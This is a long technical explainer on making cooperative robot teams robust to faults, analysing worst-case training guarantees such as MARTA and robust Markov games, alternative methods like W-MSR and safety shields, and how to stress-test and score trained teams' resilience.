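In the warehouse, a false alarm at the start of a run makes a healthy team switch to plan B and complete three fewer deliveries. If failures occur in one run out of ten, adapting yields 0.24 more deliveries per run than always using plan A, but false alarms in one healthy run out of eleven cancel that gain. If failures occur in one run out of a hundred, false alarms in about one healthy run out of 120 cancel the gain. Requiring more evidence before switching reduces false alarms but delays detection.

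Robots that hold separate beliefs can also disagree about which teammates have failed. If robot 1 has seen robot 3 spinning and robot 2 hasn't, robot 1 may switch to light loads while robot 2 waits beside a heavy crate for a partner. Robot 2 may then conclude that robot 1 has failed. Sharing beliefs by radio would help if the radios are working.

Some faults look exactly like normal behaviour. A robot with a dead battery and one waiting its turn at the aisle both stand still, and watching for another ten seconds doesn't give robot 1 ten independent pieces of evidence. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez suspect a similar problem with thrusters that stick open, because their constant push may be impossible to identify from past motion alone. They suggest deliberately exciting the system to reveal these faults. Robot 1 could similarly signal robot 3 to back up half a metre, which would take a few seconds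 if robot 3 is only waiting.

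## What does worst-case training guarantee mathematically?

A team that recognises failures can still handle some of them badly, even if it has done well in experiments. The worst-case value guarantees a minimum average return against every fault in the fault model, including untested ones. The proof takes two lines, but trained teams rarely meet its conditions.

### The guarantee and its proof

As before, $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the team's average return when the robots follow the joint policy $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\nu$. Suppose the policy $\pi^*$ attains the worst-case value $V$. Then for any adversary $\nu$ in the fault model,

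$$J(\pi^*,\nu)\;\ge\;\min_{\nu'}J(\pi^*,\nu')\;=\;V.$$

The inequality holds because no return is lower than the minimum. The equality is the definition of $\pi^*$ attaining $V$.

Accidents have no intentions, but they are a random mixture of things an adversary could do. Say that $\nu_1$ stops robot 3 in the aisle, $\nu_2$ weakens robot 1's motor, and so on, and that chance picks $\nu_k$ with probability $p_k$. The average return is then

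$$\sum_k p_k\,J(\pi^*,\nu_k)\;\ge\;\sum_k p_k\,V\;=\;V.$$

For example, the warehouse's plan B, which uses light loads, averages $7-2p$ deliveries when a robot fails with probability $p$. This average is always at least 5, the plan's worst-case result.

The guarantee covers runs without a fault only if the adversary can choose to do nothing. It usually can, since an adversary can push with zero force and an antagonist can behave like a working robot.

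The guarantee has three conditions. First, the real fault has to be in the fault model. Training against an adversary that can take at most 0.3 off a motor command guarantees nothing about a dead motor that is commanded to run at full power. Second, the simulator has to behave like the real warehouse. Third, the team has to attain $V$. If the policy's minimum is $\varepsilon$ lower than $V$, the guarantee shrinks to $V-\varepsilon$, and training doesn't reveal how large $\varepsilon$ is.

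### A learned adversary can miss the worst fault

Engineers measure the team's return against the adversary they happen to have trained, $\hat\nu$. That adversary is only one member of the fault model, so

$$J(\pi,\hat\nu)\;\ge\;\min_{\nu}J(\pi,\nu).$$

The measured return either equals the true minimum or overstates it. Suppose the team makes 7 deliveries against an adversary that has learned to block the dock, but would make only 2 with a heavy crate stuck in the aisle. The engineers would measure a minimum of 7 deliveries, although the true minimum is at most 2.

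This probably happened in Phan and colleagues' simulated factory. Protagonists trained with three-quarters of the team as antagonists completed fewer tasks with helpful partners than against antagonists. Antagonists may use any policy, so they could have lowered the completion rate further by copying the helpful partners. This suggests that they hadn't found the most harmful behaviour, although the comparison isn't an exact test because it used completion rates rather than returns.

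With a small fault model, engineers can test every possible fault. One motor can fail completely in 2,400 ways in a 600-step warehouse run, and simulating each of them ten times takes 24,000 runs, fewer than the 40,000 that Phan and colleagues used to train RADAR once. If motors fail in two different robots, the same check takes about 22 million runs, which is still possible in a fast simulator. Testing every fault becomes impossible when a motor can lose any fraction of its strength at any moment, because there are then infinitely many faults.

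A single adversary can put an upper bound on $V$, because $V$ can't exceed the most that any policy can earn against that adversary. In the four-robot factory, antagonists blocked the only way in, so no training method could guarantee any completed tasks there.

### What an average leaves open

The guarantee concerns the average over many runs, which says surprisingly little about any one of them. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10 and the average is at least 7. Let $q$ be the share of runs with a return of 2 or less. Those runs contribute at most 2 each and the others at most 10, so

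$$7\;\le\;2q+10(1-q)\;=\;10-8q,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q\le\tfrac38.$$

A team that returns 2 in three runs out of eight and 10 in the other five averages exactly 7, so the limit can't be any lower. Replacing 7 with other values gives:

| Guaranteed average | Largest possible share of runs with a return of 2 or less |
|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5% |
| 7 | 37.5% |
| 9 | 12.5% |
| 9.9 | 1.25% |

For the same reason, Plan B may not be enough for the hospital ward that needs at least 4 parcels. If the 5 deliveries it makes when a robot fails are an average, and the team can deliver at most 7, up to half of those runs could bring 3 parcels or fewer.

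An engineer who needs at least four parcels delivered can build that requirement into the reward. If a run earns 1 for at least four parcels and 0 otherwise, the average return is the probability of supplying the ward, and a worst-case value of 0.95 means at least a 95 per cent chance under any fault the model includes. This reward makes learning harder, though, because it arrives only at the end of the run and is the same for three parcels as for none. It also gives the team no reason to deliver a fifth parcel.

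Discounting also weakens the guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 500 steps from now counts for 0.7 per cent of its value. A team that earns a steady reward for 500 steps and then earns nothing more keeps over 99 per cent of its discounted return. The theorems about MARTA and robust Markov games, described below, concern discounted returns, so they guarantee little about the end of a long shift.

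### What Mguni and colleagues prove about MARTA

To attain $V$, engineers need a training method that provably reaches it. Mguni and colleagues prove this for simplified versions of MARTA, in which a Switcher breaks robots one at a time and pays a price $c$ for each faulty step. Their proof starts with a rule for calculating how much each state of the warehouse is worth. Given a current guess $v$ at those values, the value of a joint action $a$ in state $s$ is

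$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the team ends up. The rule then replaces the guess for $s$ with

$$\min\Big\{\max_{a}Q(s,a),\;\; c+\min_{i,\,a^i}\;\max_{a^{-i}}Q(s,a)\Big\}.$$

The Switcher compares two numbers. The first is the best the team can do if every robot works. The second is the best the team can do if the Switcher picks a robot $i$, that robot takes its most harmful action $a^i$, and the others respond with their best actions $a^{-i}$. The Switcher causes a fault when the second number is smaller.

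The rule is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of guessed values to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. Repeating the rule therefore brings every starting guess toward the same final values, which is why the solution exists and is unique. With $\gamma=0.99$, 459 rounds are enough to reduce an error of 10 to below 0.1. A version of Q-learning that replaces the exact sums with samples from the simulator also converges to the solution with probability 1.

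These results require a table with a separate entry for every state and joint action. Four robots on a ten-by-ten grid can be arranged in about 94 million ways, each with 625 joint moves, so the table has about 59 billion entries even without tracking parcels or battery levels. Trying each entry 100 times would take almost 6 trillion steps, roughly 12,000 times as many as Castan and Olivarez-Mendez used for their floating platform.

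Mguni and colleagues also make three assumptions about the system. Rewards must have a finite average square, which is true of any bounded reward. The process must be ergodic, which roughly means that all runs would show the same averages if they went on forever. The Switcher must cause only a finite number of faults.

Permanent failures don't fit well with ergodicity. If robot 3's battery dies and nobody replaces it, the rest of the run won't resemble the beginning. The second and third assumptions also conflict, because an ergodic process keeps returning to the same situations, so a Switcher that breaks robot 3 whenever it carries a heavy crate into the aisle will do so infinitely often. In practice, runs end and the simulator resets, which removes both problems, but the value in the theorems is a sum over an endless run.

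A second theorem replaces the table with a weighted sum of chosen features, such as the number of parcels on board and the distance to the dock. Training then converges to values whose error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times that of the best possible weighted sum. At $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is about 7, which is tolerable. A lemma in the proof also bounds how much return the team can lose by acting on the approximate values, and there the factor is

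$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\approx1{,}400.$$

If the best weighted sum is typically wrong by a hundredth of a delivery, the bound allows a loss of 14 deliveries, more than the team makes on a perfect day. The theorem may also be narrower than it seems, because its formula leaves out the team's choice among normal actions. It therefore appears to describe a Switcher that learns while the team's normal behaviour stays fixed.

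No such theorem exists for neural networks. The proof for weighted sums works because finding the best weighted sum never moves two sets of values further apart. Fitting a neural network can do so, and correcting the value of one state can make others worse. Mguni and colleagues say their guarantees don't extend directly to deep networks, and they present the theory as a reason for the Switcher's design. Every team in their experiments used deep networks, so the measured gains are the only evidence about those teams.

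### Only the Switcher pays the price

Mguni and colleagues state their main theorem in terms of the team's return alone. But the Switcher minimises the team's return plus $c$ for every faulty step, and the rule in the proof also includes $c$. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and it isn't obvious that a worst-case value still describes its solution.

In a game with a single decision, the price makes no difference to the team. The Switcher alone decides whether to pay it, so adding the payment to the team's reward would change none of the team's choices. Over many steps, however, the team can affect how often the Switcher pays, because its route determines which opportunities the Switcher gets. Suppose $c$ is 3 deliveries and the team has two routes to the dock:

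| | Deliveries without a fault | Deliveries with a fault | What the Switcher does | Deliveries made | Deliveries plus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the aisle | 10 | 6 | Causes a fault | 6 | 9 |
| Around the outside | 8 | 8 | Nothing | 8 | 8 |

The rule in the proof compares the values in the last column and sends the team through the aisle, where it makes 6 deliveries. MARTA's training program gives the team only its real reward, so the team should learn to go around the outside and make 8 deliveries. The outside route is the sensible choice here, but the convergence proof is about a slightly different game from the one the program trains on. The difference is at most $c$ times the discounted number of faulty steps, so it disappears as $c$ approaches zero.

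Engineers can still get a usable guarantee from the version with the price in it. Let $V_c$ be the highest minimum of return plus price that a team can secure, and let $N$ be the number of faults, discounted if the returns are. A team that attains $V_c$ has

$$\text{average return}\;\ge\;V_c-c\times(\text{average }N).$$

With plans A and B and $c=3$, plan B secures $V_c=7$. If a robot fails with probability $p$, the guarantee is at least $7-3p$ deliveries, and plan B actually makes $7-2p$. Engineers therefore have to subtract a known amount per fault from $V_c$ to get a guaranteed minimum. This may suit an operator with good maintenance records better than a single worst-case figure.

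A fault budget avoids the problem if $c$ is zero, because the Switcher and the team then have exactly opposite objectives. Mguni and colleagues prove convergence for the budgeted variant too.

### Does it matter who commits first?

The worst-case value assumes that the team commits to its policy and the adversary then picks the most harmful response. If the adversary commits first, the team can only do better, so

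$$\max_\pi\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;\min_\nu\max_\pi J(\pi,\nu).$$

In a finite zero-sum game between two players who may choose at random, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest the other can hold them to. Mguni and colleagues claim the same equality for MARTA and present it as the central result in their conference slides. But a robot team isn't a single player, because each robot makes its own random choices. If the robots can't coordinate those choices, the equality may not hold.

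Suppose robots 1 and 2 must take a heavy crate out through one of two doors, and both must go to the same door. Robot 3 stands in door A and robot 4 in door B. The Switcher breaks either robot 3 or robot 4. The working robot steps aside, and the broken one stays where it is. Everyone moves at the same time, and the return is 1 if the crate gets out.

| How robots 1 and 2 choose | Return they can secure |
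|---|---|
| They see which door will be blocked | 1 |
| They can't see it, but share the result of one coin toss | 0.5 |
| They can't see it, and each tosses its own coin | 0.25 |
| Each always makes the same choice | 0 |

If robots 1 and 2 each flip their own coin to pick a door, both choose the open door with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12$, and no other odds guarantee a higher chance of success. If the Switcher instead commits first, breaking robot 3 or robot 4 with equal probability, robots 1 and 2 can both go to door A every time and succeed in half the runs. The success probability is therefore 0.25 when the team commits first and 0.5 when the Switcher does. Mguni and colleagues define the team's policy as a separate policy for each robot, so this looks like a counterexample to the equality they claim.

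Von Stengel and Koller showed for the general problem, in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997), that the independent random choices that secure the highest minimum return also form an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own policy alone. They also showed that no other equilibrium is better for the team. The team still loses any return that correlation would have added. In the warehouse, engineers can easily add correlation by loading the same list of random numbers into robots 1 and 2 before the run, which raises the secured return from 0.25 to 0.5.

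The rule in MARTA's proof gives 1 here because the working robots choose their actions after the failed robot does. The rule also assumes they know the full state of the warehouse, so the result is what a central controller with perfect information could achieve, whereas MARTA's robots act on their own observations. After training, QMIX and VDN, the algorithms MARTA builds on, normally pick the action with the highest estimated value, so a team using them falls in the last row.

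The last row is too pessimistic for accidents, because robots 3 and 4 don't fail in response to which door their teammates prefer. If the two are equally likely to fail, a team that always uses door A succeeds half the time without flipping any coins. Random choices protect against an opponent that can predict the team, but for accidental faults they would matter mainly if one door failed much more often than engineers expected.

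### Errors in the model: robust Markov games

Even without faults, the warehouse may behave differently from the simulator because the simulator was wrong from the start, for example about the friction of the floor. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) model such errors with a robust Markov game in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. For each state, engineers list which rewards and which probabilities of reaching each next state they consider possible. An imaginary player called nature then picks the worst of these for each robot separately.

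The solution is a robust equilibrium, in which no robot can raise its own worst-case return by changing its policy alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that one exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the sets of possibilities over which the worst case is taken are closed and bounded.

An equilibrium may be much worse than the best team policy, even when all the robots share the same reward. Suppose two robots make 10 deliveries if both go for heavy loads, 7 if both go for light ones, and 3 if they choose differently, because the one at the heavy load waits for help. Both choosing light loads is an equilibrium, since either robot would lower the total to 3 by switching alone. So a proof that training converges to an equilibrium doesn't establish that the team attains $V$, and neither does Mguni and colleagues' result that no single MARTA agent can improve the team's reward.

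Nature may also pick a different entry in every state, which suits some errors better than others. A real floor has roughly the same friction all day, but nature can make it slippery wherever robot 1 has to brake and rough wherever it has to turn. The guarantee still holds for the real floor, but it is lower than necessary. A limit such as "at most one robot fails per run" can't be expressed as a separate list for each state unless the state includes the number of failures so far, as it does in MARTA's budgeted variant.

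Finding the equilibrium is harder than proving it exists. Zhang and colleagues' Q-learning method has to solve a game at every update, which can be very slow, and it converges only under extra conditions. They describe convergence without restrictive assumptions as an open problem. Their policies also depend on the full state, as they do in MARTA's proof.

For larger problems they used neural networks, to which the convergence proof doesn't apply, and tested them with noise in the rewards rather than with failing robots. In one test an agent tried to occupy a target while an opponent got in its way. Against an opponent trained with the robust method, these were the average numbers of steps it spent on the target:

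| Agent's training | No noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (MADDPG) | 16.8 | 1.3 |
| Robust | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The robust agent did better than the ordinary agent under heavy noise but about two-thirds worse without noise. In other tests, such as a predator-prey game, robust training helped even without noise.

### Guarantees without a learned adversary

Other methods provide guarantees about a robot team without training an adversary. In W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), robots that have to agree on a number discard extreme values. Resilient submodular planning assigns cameras or other sensors so that losing some does limited harm. A safety shield checks each action just before a robot carries it out.

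| Method | What is proved | Fault model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-MSR | Working robots approach agreement on a value within the range they started from | At most $F$ faulty neighbours per working robot, which may send anything | Many radio links, and the agreed value may not be the average |
| Resilient submodular planning | The team keeps a minimum share of the best possible result | At most $K$ failed sensors, with radios intact | Several rounds of messages, and less coverage when nothing fails |
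| Safety shield | Robots never enter a state that the designers marked as unsafe | Whatever faults the shield's model of the robot includes | A check at every step, and interruptions to the work |

In W-MSR, each robot ignores up to $F$ of the highest received values above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest below it, then averages what remains with its own value. Suppose the robots estimate how many parcels are waiting. Robots 1, 2 and 4 report 10, 12 and 14, and the faulty robot 3 reports 100. A plain average of all four is 34. With $F=1$, every working robot discards the 100. Robot 1 moves to 12, while robots 2 and 4 also discard the 10 and move to 13. After more rounds, all three approach 13, which is close to but not equal to their initial average of 12.

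A sufficient condition on the radio network is that, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside its own group. For $F=1$, a team in full radio contact needs at least five robots to meet this condition. If at most one robot in the whole team is faulty, a weaker condition is enough, and four robots in full contact meet it. Robots spread out between metal shelves may lose radio links, and the guarantee may then no longer hold. The guarantee also covers only agreement on a number, not moving a robot that has stopped in the aisle.

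*Distributed Resilient Submodular Action Selection in Adversarial Environments* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) deals with tasks that have diminishing returns, such as when an extra camera adds less because other cameras already cover much of the area. Each robot picks one action, and then up to $K$ sensors fail in the most harmful combination. The method first picks out the $K$ robots with the most valuable individual views and assumes their sensors will fail. The other robots then choose their actions as if those views didn't exist.

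Suppose robot 1 can watch the aisle, where 10 parcels pass, or a side door, where 5 pass. Robot 2 can watch the aisle or the dock, where 6 pass. The obvious plan puts robot 1 on the aisle and robot 2 on the dock. This covers 16 parcels, but only 6 if robot 1's camera fails. Under the resilient method with $K=1$, both robots watch the aisle. They cover 10 parcels if either camera fails, but still only 10 if neither does.

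For a team of $N$ robots, the method secures at least this share of the best possible result after $K$ failures:

$$\max\left\{\frac{1-c_f}{1+c_f},\;\frac{1}{1+K},\;\frac{1}{N-K}\right\}.$$

The curvature $c_f$ is 0 if the views never overlap and 1 if some robot's view adds nothing to the others. When $c_f=1$, the guarantee is half the best result for five robots with three failures, but only 5 per cent for 50 robots with 30 failures. When $c_f=0.2$, the guarantee is 67 per cent for any team size.

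The results were much better than the guarantee. In 200 simulated trials with five robots and three failures, the method achieved between 77 and 100 per cent of the optimum. A method that ignored failures dropped as low as 55 per cent, and random choices as low as 35 per cent. For 30 to 50 robots, Liu and colleagues couldn't calculate the worst failures, so they used an attacker that picks failures greedily, one at a time. Like a learned adversary, this attacker can miss the worst failures, so those measurements may overstate the true minimum, but the proven bound still holds.

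The fault model is mild because a failed sensor only stops contributing. Its robot still communicates and doesn't obstruct the others. A robot that holds its teammates back, like those with dead motors in Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm, would violate the model's assumptions.

A shield gives the only guarantee here that holds at every step of every run. Before robot 1 drives forward, the shield checks whether the robot could still stop in time afterwards, and brakes if it couldn't. At 1 metre per second, with a decision every tenth of a second and brakes that slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second, robot 1 needs 0.6 metres of free floor. If the brakes may have lost half their strength, it needs 1.1 metres. A shield that assumes healthy brakes lets a robot with half-strength brakes come too close, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.7 metres per second. The guarantee therefore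 holds only if the fault model covers the faults that occur, and training against a learned adversary has the same limitation.

Mguni and colleagues object that shields need a check at every step and that the computation grows with the number of robots. MARTA avoids this computation because nothing supervises the robots after training, but that also means nothing stops them from making a dangerous move. A shield can't guarantee deliveries, because it allows a team to never leave its chargers. Engineers can combine the two by running a trained team under a shield. The shield should then also be active during training, because robots that have learned to pass each other with half a metre to spare would otherwise brake for much of the day.

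## How should a trained team be tested for failures it may meet?

Proofs seldom cover neural-network policies, so engineers have to rely mainly on tests. Training already produces one score, the team's return against the adversary it trained with, but a good score is weak evidence of robustness. The team may have learned to handle only that adversary's behavior, as Xue and colleagues' message filter did, or the adversary may have missed the most harmful faults.

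### Five tests for one team

A more convincing set of tests starts with normal operation and moves towards conditions that the team has never met:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | Work lost to excessive caution | Everything about faults |
| Random faults at realistic rates | How often the team fails in ordinary use | Rare faults that never came up |
| Held-out adversaries | Defences that work only against the training adversary | Weaknesses peculiar to this team |
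| New adversary trained against the frozen team | Weaknesses peculiar to this team | Weaknesses that the new adversary didn't find |
| Faults outside the fault model | Whether robustness extends beyond training | Faults that nobody thought of |

The no-fault test comes first because the other tests reveal little about a team that can't do its job even when every robot works.

Tests with random faults are more informative if engineers also simulate each kind of fault separately. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) measures an example swarm of 25 delivery robots with every robot working, then with one robot faulty, then with the faulty robot removed. The third measurement lets engineers separate the loss of one robot's work from the harm a broken robot does by staying. The swarm tolerated up to three robots that couldn't communicate, but not even one that couldn't deliver items. For motor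 faults, *AERoS* (2023), a guide to checking the safety of robot swarms, suggests that simulated or physical tests may be easier than a formal model, because a faulty wheel moves in complicated ways.

Training one new adversary against the frozen team may not expose a weakness. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of discovering that a heavy crate can block the aisle, ten independent attempts have about an 89 per cent chance of discovering it at least once.

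Engineers can also search for harmful faults without training a new policy for each set of agents they target. In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhou and Liu watch the frozen team, with some random actions mixed in, and train a network to predict the team's return from the state and the joint action. At each step of the test, their program makes 400 random guesses about which agents to mislead and which wrong action each should take. It repeatedly combines guesses and keeps the more harmful ones, then calculates small sensor errors that push the chosen agents towards those actions.

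The number of victims can change from one step to the next. Zhou and Liu report that the method disrupted StarCraft teams effectively with only one or two victims. However, its predictions assume that the team will act almost normally after the current step, so the search may overlook errors that do harm only in combination. In a team of four robots with five moves each, two victims can go wrong in only $6\times25=150$ ways per step, so engineers don't need a clever search. Five victims among 20 such robots can go wrong in about 48 million ways per step.

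Engineers can reserve some faults for testing before training begins, so that the team is tested on faults outside the fault model. If the team trains with weak motors and stopped robots, the engineers might test it with a robot that keeps repeating its last command, or with messages that arrive three seconds late. If the team fails with late messages and the engineers retrain it on them, the fault model now includes late messages, and the next test needs a different fault.

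### Using antagonists as a test suite

The antagonists from one team's training can serve as held-out adversaries for another. Phan and colleagues designed ARTS for testing as well as training. During a test, the algorithm runs as it does in training, but no policy learns. Saved antagonists replace some of the tested team's protagonists at random, and the antagonist ratio sets the difficulty. Testers don't need to know how the team's policies work, and they can rerun the same suite after a software update.

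Each set of antagonists received a "flaw probability" score, which is 1 minus the protagonists' completion rate. With four robots, the antagonists from QMixMax scored highest, at 0.67. With eight, DQN antagonists trained at a ratio of 0.75 scored highest, at 0.71. Replacement robots that acted at random scored lowest for both team sizes and exceeded 0.5 only with eight robots.

A score of 0.67 means that two-thirds of the working robots didn't finish. The score doesn't measure the share of defects the suite found, because antagonists that block the only entrance would score high even against a flawless team. To measure that share, engineers could plant known defects in copies of a good team and count how many of those copies the suite identifies.

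The comparison with random replacements also favours the learned antagonists because they replaced at least three-quarters of the team, while random robots replaced half. In the tests with eight robots, one of the six tested teams never completed anything. If all six counted equally, that team contributed 0.17 of the 0.71, and the other five averaged 0.65. Learned antagonists are probably better testers than random ones, but these figures don't show by how much.

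Phan and colleagues state that ARTS cannot verify a system, because a team that passes might still be faulty. They call a team that passes a variety of test suites resilient rather than correct.

### Ideal, cooperative and worst-case performance

With RADAR, Phan and colleagues turned held-out partners into three separate measures:

- Ideal performance is the team's score with the robots it trained with and no failures.
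- Cooperative performance is its score when working robots from another training process replace half the team.
- Worst-case performance, as before, is its lowest average score across all the sets of new partners.

They note that most research on cooperative teams reports only the ideal score. That score can hide private conventions. Suppose all four warehouse robots have learned to pass each other on the left. They never collide in the ideal test, but two new robots that pass on the right could block the aisle even though nothing has broken. An average over all the tests could also hide this problem if the team does very well in the others.

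A full test of 40 sets of partners, with 50 runs each, takes only 2,000 runs, compared with 40,000 to train a RADAR team. The test also uses the same partners for every method, which makes comparisons fairer than giving each team its own new adversary. But engineers can't use a fixed suite to search for a weakness that only one team has, so they also need to test each team against its own new adversary.

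Phan and colleagues repeated the full test after every ten training runs to follow progress. Repeating the test is harmless if engineers only plot the results. But if they keep the version of the team that scored highest, they have selected it to suit the partners in that test, and they need a different suite for the final test.

The lowest of many scores is also likely to be below the true success rate. Suppose a lone working robot has a true success rate of 80 per cent with each of 40 sets of partners. If engineers test each set with 50 runs, the lowest of the 40 results will typically be about 68 per cent by chance alone. They can correct for this by running the worst set again and using only the new runs.

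### Looking for failures that are likely as well as damaging

A new adversary may find a failure that would almost never happen. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way to fail, because almost any system can fail if conditions are bad enough (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptive Stress Testing*). For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane too late for anyone to react.

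The method needs a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability for each disturbance. A learning program then chooses the disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the standard reward, which amounts to

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid s_t)\;-\;d.$$

Here $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. The distance $d$ is zero if the system fails and otherwise measures how far it was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program ranks the most probable way to fail highest.

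Suppose two robots meet head-on in the aisle if two particular messages are lost, each with probability 0.05, which gives a joint probability of 0.0025. The same blockage happens if two particular motors fail within the same minute. If each robot fails once every eight hours, the joint probability for the motors is about 0.000004. An adversary rewarded only for damage scores both routes equally, while adaptive stress testing also favors likely failures, so it finds the lost messages, which are almost 600 times as likely.

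Engineers have to scale $d$ so that a miss always lowers the reward more than an unlikely disturbance does. Without that scaling, the failure caused by the lost messages gives a reward of −6.0, while a near miss with a probability of 0.5 and a distance of 1 gives −1.7, so the program would select the near miss over the real failure.

Lasting faults also need care, because Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, given the state. If a motor has a 1 per cent chance of cutting out at each step, the probability that it is out for ten steps in a row is $10^{-20}$, and the program will ignore that case. The simulator's state has to record that the motor is broken, so that the improbable failure is counted once instead of at every step.

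Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near-collisions and reported their findings to the developers. A second version of the method searches for failures that happen with the new system but not with an older one. Engineers could use it to find where a robustly trained team does worse than an ordinary one.

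*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extends the test to denser traffic. A learned system adjusts the speeds of several simulated aircraft on two crossing routes to keep them apart. A learned adversary controls several other aircraft and can slow them down, hold their speed or accelerate them every 12 seconds. The aircraft it controls change at random, so it can't rely on a fixed arrangement. A second method searches for dangerous environment settings, and a third combines the two. Guo and colleagues report that the framework found diverse failures.

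Their reward for the adversary has no probability term, though, so the adversary finds dangerous behaviour regardless of how likely that behaviour is. It earns 1 for a conflict, when another aircraft is less than three nautical miles away, and the run then ends. At distances from three to ten miles, it earns between 0 and 1. If the reward falls steadily from 1 to 0 over that range, staying four miles away for two steps earns about 1.7, more than causing a conflict at once. The adversary may therefore learn to follow other aircraft closely without causing a conflict, so a low count of conflicts wouldn't prove that the system is safe.

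Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to discover unavoidable failures and to repeat the same type. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures. In the warehouse, engineers could similarly exclude unavoidable failures, such as those caused by blocking the only entrance. Adaptive stress testing remains in use, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it for ships and other maritime systems.

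### Does robustness to one problem carry over to another?

If robustness to one kind of fault carried over to others, engineers could test a few faults and infer the rest. The broadest check of this is an October 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which covers 18 tasks in four simulated environments and three MARL algorithms. The researchers trained teams without disturbances, changing one training setting at a time, and tested the finished teams in 27 ways: one test without disturbances, 13 of robustness, and 13 of resilience. With 34 training configurations and five random starts for each task, this makes 82,620 experiments.

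Li and colleagues used 13 disturbances. Six affected what the agents observed and six affected their actions. In each group, the errors were random, chosen to do the most immediate harm, or chosen by a learned adversary. They affected either all agents at a strength of 0.1 or a single agent at 0.2. For the last disturbance, the researchers varied properties such as mass and speed and recorded the worst of 50 runs.

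Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated well were usually robust and resilient too. This link weakened as disturbances did more damage. A good score in fault-free tests is therefore some evidence that a team will handle small problems, but much weaker evidence that it will handle severe ones.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance, whether to observations, actions or the environment, carried over poorly to the other kinds. It also carried over poorly between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. For example, teams trained with MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while teams trained with the other two algorithms, MAPPO and HAPPO, coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues recommend testing each kind of disturbance separately, on individual agents as well as the whole team.

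They describe the different kinds as "uncorrelated", but their test shows only that correlations between kinds were lower than correlations within a kind, which leaves room for some carry-over. The single-agent disturbances were also twice as strong as those that affected every agent, so strength may explain part of the difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them. Most of these teams had trained without disturbances, so the results mainly concern robustness that arose as a by-product of ordinary training, although the ATLA-trained StarCraft teams had a similar gap.

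An apparent advantage of adversarial training could disappear if engineers tuned the ordinary team as carefully as the adversarially trained one. In Li and colleagues' study, training settings influenced the results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of the 18 tasks. Choosing the best settings for each task raised average robustness by 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent. Some of that gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of scores that they then reported. But the settings also raised robustness by 66 per cent when the researchers trained new teams with ERNIE, an existing method for robust training.

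### Measuring recovery over time

Li and colleagues' resilience is a single return, so it doesn't show whether a team recovered quickly or merely lost little. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, compare performance over time with a reference curve from runs without a disruption. They divide the time after the disruption at the point where performance is lowest. The failure profile $F$ is the team's total performance up to that point divided by the reference total, and the recovery profile $G$ is the same ratio for the time afterwards. The score is

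$$J=\frac{t_i+F\,\Delta t_f+G\,\Delta t_r}{t_i+\Delta t_f+\Delta t_r},$$

where $t_i$ is the time before the disruption, $\Delta t_f$ the time to the lowest point, and $\Delta t_r$ the time allowed for recovery.

Take the two earlier teams that normally make ten deliveries an hour, and suppose their radios fail after one hour. Both reach their lowest point an hour later, and the engineers then watch them for three more hours:

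| | Deliveries in the failure hour | $F$ | Deliveries in the next three hours | $G$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that loses little but recovers slowly | 7 | 0.70 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Team that loses a lot but recovers quickly | 3 | 0.30 | 29 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The scores are almost equal although the teams behave very differently, so engineers should report $F$ and $G$ as well as $J$. The score also depends on when the disruption happens, so comparisons are fair only if $t_i$ is the same. If the radios fail after 15 hours instead of one, the same responses score 0.95 and 0.96.

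For repeated disruptions, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues reward improvement. Two scores $J_1$ and $J_2$ combine into

$$\frac{J_1+J_2}{2}\,\big(1+J_2-J_1\big).$$

A team that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets an overall score of 0.84, while one that scores 0.8 both times gets 0.80. Rewarding improvement makes sense for a system that learns from each disruption. But a robot team with fixed policies doesn't learn between faults, so the formula may give it a higher score just for meeting the harder fault first.

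The harmonic mean combines measures of performance, such as the amount of food left and how evenly the agents share it, into one score. A low value pulls this score down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.45 but an ordinary average of 0.6.

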